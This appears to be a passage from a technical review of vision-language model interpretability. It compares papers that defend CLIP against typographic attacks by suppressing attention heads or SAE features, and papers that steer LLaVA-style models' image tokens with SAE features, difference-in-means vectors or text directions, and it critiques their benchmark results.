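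| Dictionary, text score | 70.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| Random directions | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

The last row comes from the sampling paper, where the trained dictionary does no better than random directions on attacked images. An appendix to the dictionary paper has a similar result. Heads can be ranked without a dictionary, by how much their output depends on text patches, and this ranking predicts each head's importance better than the dictionary's text score does. The dictionary is useful mainly for the Clarity Score, which works without adding any text to the images.

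The paper's headline gain of "up to 46.9%" is in percentage points. It is for ViT-H/14 on Disentangling, where accuracy rises from 39.4% to 86.2%. The percentages fit a set of 160 images, so the gain is 75 more correct answers. The percentages for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify in the same comparison fit 180 images, so the methods were probably not tested on the same set. The abstract also gives a loss of up to 1% on ordinary images, but 1% is the average loss for the Clarity Score. The largest loss is 3.3 points, for ViT-bigG.

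A refinement removes most of that loss by suppressing a head only on images where the head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. This reduces the loss for ViT-bigG to 0.4 points, but also lowers average accuracy on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

### Random heads as a control

The dictionary paper includes a control, missing from the other head experiments, which shows that the choice of heads matters a great deal in CLIP. For each CLIP model, Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the selected set. The average change in accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, depending on the model, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points on average. The heads chosen by Clarity Score beat the best of the 20 random sets in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

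The paper also tests multimodal models on RIO-Bench, with dictionaries trained on each model's own vision encoder. It scores answers to multiple-choice questions, not descriptions in the model's own words. The gains are similar to those from random directions, at most about two points for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and almost nothing for InternVL3.5. For Gemma 3 12B, there is a comparison with one random set of heads:

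| RIO-Bench accuracy | No edit | Selected heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No misleading word | 94.76% | 94.63% | 94.31% |
| Easy | 50.69% | 51.67% | 51.83% |
| Medium | 48.61% | 49.65% | 49.62% |
| Hard | 46.65% | 46.90% | 46.02% |

On the easy and medium levels, random heads help as much as selected ones. Perhaps any small disturbance late in the encoder blurs fine detail, which matters more for reading than for recognising an object. The selected heads do better only on the hard level, by 28 answers out of 3,166, so Liu and colleagues do not claim that their selection works better in multimodal models.

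This result also weakens the case that the gains in the sampling paper come from removing the heads that read text. The effect on Qwen3-VL-8B is too consistent to be chance, since the refined version of the edit gives 143 more correct answers out of 9,498. But the paper doesn't test removing a random set of heads from that model, so the cause of the gain is unclear.

### Which steps have been tested together

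| Study | What the edit changes | CLIP under attack | Multimodal model's answers | Ability to read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | SAE features | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hufe and colleagues | Heads' updates to the CLS token | Tested | Not tested | Tested in CLIP |
| Liu and colleagues, random directions | Whole heads | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, dictionaries | Whole heads | Tested | Tested | Not tested |

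Only Joseph and colleagues use SAE features to defend CLIP, and they don't test the effect on a multimodal model's answers. The two papers by Liu and colleagues study attention heads and do test a multimodal model's answers, but the edit they use there is not the one that works so well in CLIP, and the vision encoders also differ. No study shows that the same edit to an SAE feature both improves CLIP's classification and leads a language model to a correct answer, and none of the four tests LLaVA.

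The missing experiment looks feasible. Pach and colleagues have published SAEs, and the selection method of Joseph and colleagues needs only images with and without added words. One could suppress the selected features in the patch tokens that LLaVA reads and then run RIO-Bench. Suppressing equally active random features would serve as a control, and a reading test would measure any loss in the model's ability to read. Unlike switching off late heads, this edit would act on the patches that show the letters.

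## Steering the same kind of model with other directions or at later layers

Most of the edits so far change the vision encoder, and most follow an SAE feature. An experimenter can also edit image tokens, the vectors that the projector passes to the language model, at any layer of the language model, since each token keeps a running vector there. The direction can also come from a much simpler method than an SAE, such as difference-in-means.

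An edit in the language model can also reach the question and answer tokens, which an edit in the vision encoder doesn't touch directly. An edit to those tokens may change the text without changing what the model has taken from the picture, so it matters which tokens the edit covers in each experiment below.

### From hay bales to pizza

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) edited only the image tokens inside the language model of LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA 1.6). They used the version with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

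They first averaged each picture's image tokens at one layer and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict its ImageNet class. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained on the output of dedicated vision models. But a probe can succeed using information that the model itself doesn't use, so for steering they used difference-in-means, subtracting the average for a source class from the average for a target class.

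They showed the model a picture of the source class and added a multiple of this vector to every image token. This edit pushes away from what is in the picture as well as towards the target, whereas clamping one feature upwards only pushes towards the target.

The main test used 50 random pairs of classes (the appendix gives 200) and questions such as where one would normally find the thing in the picture. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored how far each answer had moved towards the target class and whether it was still coherent. Human raters largely agreed with both scores. Rajaram and colleagues plot the trade-off between the scores but give no success rate for each layer. The plots show a better trade-off at the earlier layers, where a push of the same size has more effect.

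The steered answers often keep something of the original scene. Steering an image of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" makes the model describe a picnic. When an image of two lions is steered towards "backpack", the model first describes two people in lion costumes, then two people wearing backpacks. A direction that only made the model repeat a word would not combine the new class with the rest of the picture in this way.

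### Where image tokens stop mattering

To find out why late edits do little, Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This ruined the descriptions in the early layers, but had a negligible effect on their coherence after layer 12 of Vicuna's 32. By then, the visual information needed for a coherent description has apparently moved to the text tokens, so editing the image tokens comes too late. A coherent description can still get a detail wrong, however, so some visual information may move after layer 12.

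In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, though they wanted to make its answers more accurate rather than insert a concept. Their method sorts the features of an SAE into 64 groups, and a small trained network picks the groups relevant to the question. The method then strengthens the features in those groups in the patches that show them most clearly. A second step, at a later layer, weakens the directions that dominate the image tokens.

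They tried the first step at five layers of the language model. CV-Bench, the benchmark in the table, has questions about counting, depth, distance and the relative position of objects.

| Layer of the main edit | CV-Bench overall | Distance questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| 4 | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 85.7% |
| 12 | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| 16 | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 77.0% |

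With random groups of features, the overall score was 78.6%, so the gain at layer 8 depends on which features are grouped together. The method helped much less consistently on LLaVA-1.6-7B. Its score rose by 12.1 points on questions about relative position, fell by 8.3 on counting, and rose by 1.4 overall.

Both studies favour early layers within the language model, but neither tests the same edit in the vision encoder. An edit at the encoder's output, like the pencil clamp in LLaVA, at least takes effect before the language model processes the image tokens.

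### Clamping a late layer

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, steered at a layer well past the CLIP encoder. They trained an SAE with about 131,000 features on layer 25 of a LLaVA-NeXT model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. A larger multimodal model, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, labelled the features from the images that activated them most. To steer, they clamped one feature on all tokens, including text tokens.

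The examples show strong effects. Turning up a feature for canoes and kayaks moves a story about Alice and Bob from a living room to calm water. Steering with a feature that activates on pictures of people eating turns Bob into a greedy businessman. The printed prompt for this second story contains no image, so the edit must act through the text tokens. The second story therefore shows that a feature found in pictures can steer writing, but it is not evidence that steering changes what the model sees.

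The clamps had far less effect on a white image. When Zhang and colleagues clamped 100 object features and asked the model what it saw, only 11 changed the answer at all. The encoder clamps of Pach and colleagues seem to have worked much better. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues clamped at a late layer, where edits to image tokens have little influence. The questions also differed, since Pach and colleagues required a one-word answer. Asking the same question while clamping at several layers of one model would separate the two explanations.

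Zhang and colleagues also try to correct a mistake. Given a map that does not show Bolivia, the model answers that, according to the image, Bolivia covers part of the Amazon Basin. They raise a feature that responds to the word "Barcelona" on street signs, hoping to make the model rely more on text in the image. The model then says that Bolivia is not shown "in its entirety" and that the map is unclear. This is more cautious, but the correct answer is no. A second text feature, for "Los" on traffic signs, also produces a hedge. Clamping unrelated features to the same value would show whether the hedging depends on text features or whether any disturbance produces it.

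### Directions from text

Rajaram and colleagues tested whether the language model's own directions for words could steer image tokens, which would make it possible to find a direction for "pizza" without images. They got these directions in two ways. One was to take the vector that the model uses to score a word as its next output. The other was to run the word through the language model and take its running vector at the layer they wanted to edit. As before, they subtracted the source class's vector from the target class's. Neither kind of direction steered the image tokens better than random vectors did, and both did far worse than the averages from images.

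Their SAEs suggest an explanation. They trained one at each of five layers, on a mixture of image and text tokens, and asked raters whether each feature's top images and top text had the same meaning. The share of features for which they did rose with depth. Image and text representations therefore become more alike in the later layers, where the model no longer makes much use of the image tokens. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) also reports features shared between images and text in LLaVA-1.5, based on preliminary experiments.

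This convergence does not happen in every model. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE trained only on text could reconstruct image tokens. The SAE reconstructed them well only near the last layers in models built on Gemma 2, and poorly at every layer in one built on Llama 3.1.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They took a "red" direction from a text SAE for Gemma 2 and added it to the image tokens of a plain yellow-orange picture in PaliGemma2-10B, a multimodal model built on Gemma 2. As they raised the strength, the most likely answer became "orange", and then "red".

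Both findings can be true. PaliGemma2 lets image and question tokens attend to each other, which may bring their representations closer together, and a colour may be easier to share than an ImageNet class. But the "red" example means we can't generalise the failure in LLaVA-NeXT to all multimodal models.

### Training the projector to fit a text SAE

Kravets and colleagues make the image tokens fit the text directions in advance. Their method, VISTA, starts from a frozen vision encoder, a frozen language model and existing SAEs for that language model, whose features already have labels. Only the projector learns. It has to help the language model produce the right text, as in LLaVA, and a second term penalises image tokens that the text SAE reconstructs badly:

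loss = text loss + average over layers of ‖SAE(image token) − image token‖²

The second term covers the first five layers. After training, an experimenter can add the text feature for "cat" to the patches that show a dog. In the paper's opening illustration, this changes "a running dog" to "a running cat". In practice, Kravets and colleagues add or subtract ten times the feature's direction in the first two or three layers of the language model.

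They tested removal and replacement on 100 photographs of everyday scenes, and compared VISTA with SAE edits inside CLIP. One set of edits follows the method of Pach and colleagues. Another uses PatchSAE, an earlier SAE for CLIP's patch tokens, which they adapted for steering. A language model gave each edited description 2 points if the edit worked and added nothing false, 1 point if it worked but the description included invented details, and 0 if it failed. The number of points is out of 2 on average:

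| Edit | Vision encoder | Clean removals | Removals with invented details | Failed removals | Points, removal | Points, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE in the encoder, all patches | CLIP | 11 | 84 | 5 | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| SAE in the encoder, object's patches | CLIP | 24 | 23 | 53 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches | CLIP | 5 | 55 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | CLIP | 13 | 20 | 67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
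| Text SAE, VISTA projector | CLIP | 18 | 4 | 78 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text SAE, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 10 | 2 | 88 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text SAE, VISTA projector | DINOv2 | 47 | 49 | 4 | 1.43 | 1.46 |

Kravets and colleagues report improvements of 35% in removal and 47% in replacement, and conclude that steering in the language model gives better control than steering the vision encoder. But those figures compare VISTA on DINOv2 with encoder edits on CLIP, so both the encoder and the place of steering differ. When both methods use CLIP and edit only the object's patches, the encoder edits do better on both tasks. The results table has no row for an SAE edit inside DINOv2, which is needed to compare the methods on that encoder.

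DINOv2 probably matters so much because its patch tokens mostly represent what is in their own patch. Kravets and colleagues found the image token that most strongly activated an object's feature and checked whether it lay on the object. With the smallest Gemma model, the token lay on the object in 93% of cases for DINOv2 and 20% for CLIP. If CLIP stores "dog" elsewhere, editing the patches that show the dog will have little effect. This also helps explain why clamping all of CLIP's patches removed the object in 95 of 100 cases but usually added false details, while clamping only the object's patches failed in more than half.

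The CLIP baseline may also be weaker than the original method. Kravets and colleagues describe its SAE as trained on global CLIP tokens, but for steering, Pach and colleagues used an SAE trained on randomly chosen individual tokens. If that description is accurate, the baseline applied its SAE to a kind of vector the SAE was not trained on.

The last two rows are the best evidence for VISTA. They use the same encoder and the same edit, and training the projector to fit the text SAE raises the removal score from 0.22 to 1.43. Text directions hardly work on image tokens from an ordinary projector, which agrees with the result from LLaVA-NeXT. The method requires a new projector, which takes about 200 GPU hours to train for the smaller models, so it can't be used to test what an existing LLaVA already does.

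Removing a concept also has the familiar side effect of making the language model name something else in its place. With "cat" subtracted, it describes a cat on a couch as a person on a couch, and a bird on a branch as a fish hanging from it. Kravets and colleagues think that subtraction leaves the patches without a clear meaning and that the language model substitutes something plausible.

### SAE features against simple averages

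In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram and colleagues computed a steering vector from averages, then looked for a small set of SAE features whose weighted sum pointed in nearly the same direction. With as few as 20 features, the sum steered about as well as the original vector. Features with positive weights activated on images of the target class, and those with negative weights activated on images of the source class. But the researchers needed the averages to know which 20 of about 32,000 features to combine, and the test doesn't show that they could have found those features from the labels.

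Gan and colleagues compare the methods more directly. They wrote short sentences about spatial relations and about counting, and marked the word in each that carried the idea. From these, they made three kinds of steering vector in the text-only language model:

- For the SAE vector, they took the features that the marked words activated most, had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, and averaged the directions of the rest.
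- For the mean-shift vector, they subtracted the average vector of the other words from the average vector of the marked words.
- For the probe vector, they trained a linear classifier to tell marked words from the others and used its direction.

They added each vector to the image tokens, the text tokens, or both, in three multimodal models built on these language models. The table gives accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial-relation questions for the SAE and mean-shift vectors.

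| Model | No edit | SAE, text tokens | Mean shift, text tokens | SAE, image tokens | Mean shift, image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% | 76.7% |

Mean shift worked best on text tokens, but the SAE vector did as well or slightly better on image tokens, so the results only partly support Gan and colleagues' conclusion that mean shift works best. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 150 questions, which would make the gaps in the last two columns two questions at most. On counting, the two methods differed by at most two questions, whichever tokens they edited. The probe vectors mostly did worse than mean shift, and adding a helpful instruction to the prompt changed accuracy by −2 to +2 points.

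Mean shift's largest gains on spatial relations also occur when the edits include the text tokens. Making the word "left" more prominent in the question may help the model answer without changing how it represents the picture. The image columns are the relevant ones for steering how a model represents a picture, and the choice of method made almost no difference in those columns.

The stronger case against SAEs comes from text-only language models. Gan and colleagues cite AxBench (2025), where simple methods beat SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), by Arad and colleagues, partly responds to AxBench and improves results by choosing features for their effect on the output. Neither work involves images, but the dispute suggests a weakness in the comparison by Gan and colleagues. They chose features by what activates them and by their labels, and Arad and colleagues criticise that kind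 of selection.

The closest evidence on edits inside LLaVA's own vision encoder is still Pach and colleagues' comparison of SAE features with difference-in-means vectors, in which the SAE features did less damage to the rest of the answer. One possible reason is that an average over photographs of dogs also picks up grass, leads and owners. An experimenter could test this by adapting the 20-feature approximation from *Line of Sight* to rebuild each difference-in-means vector in CLIP from a few SAE features, then dropping those for grass and owners and checking whether the damage falls while the dog still appears in the text.
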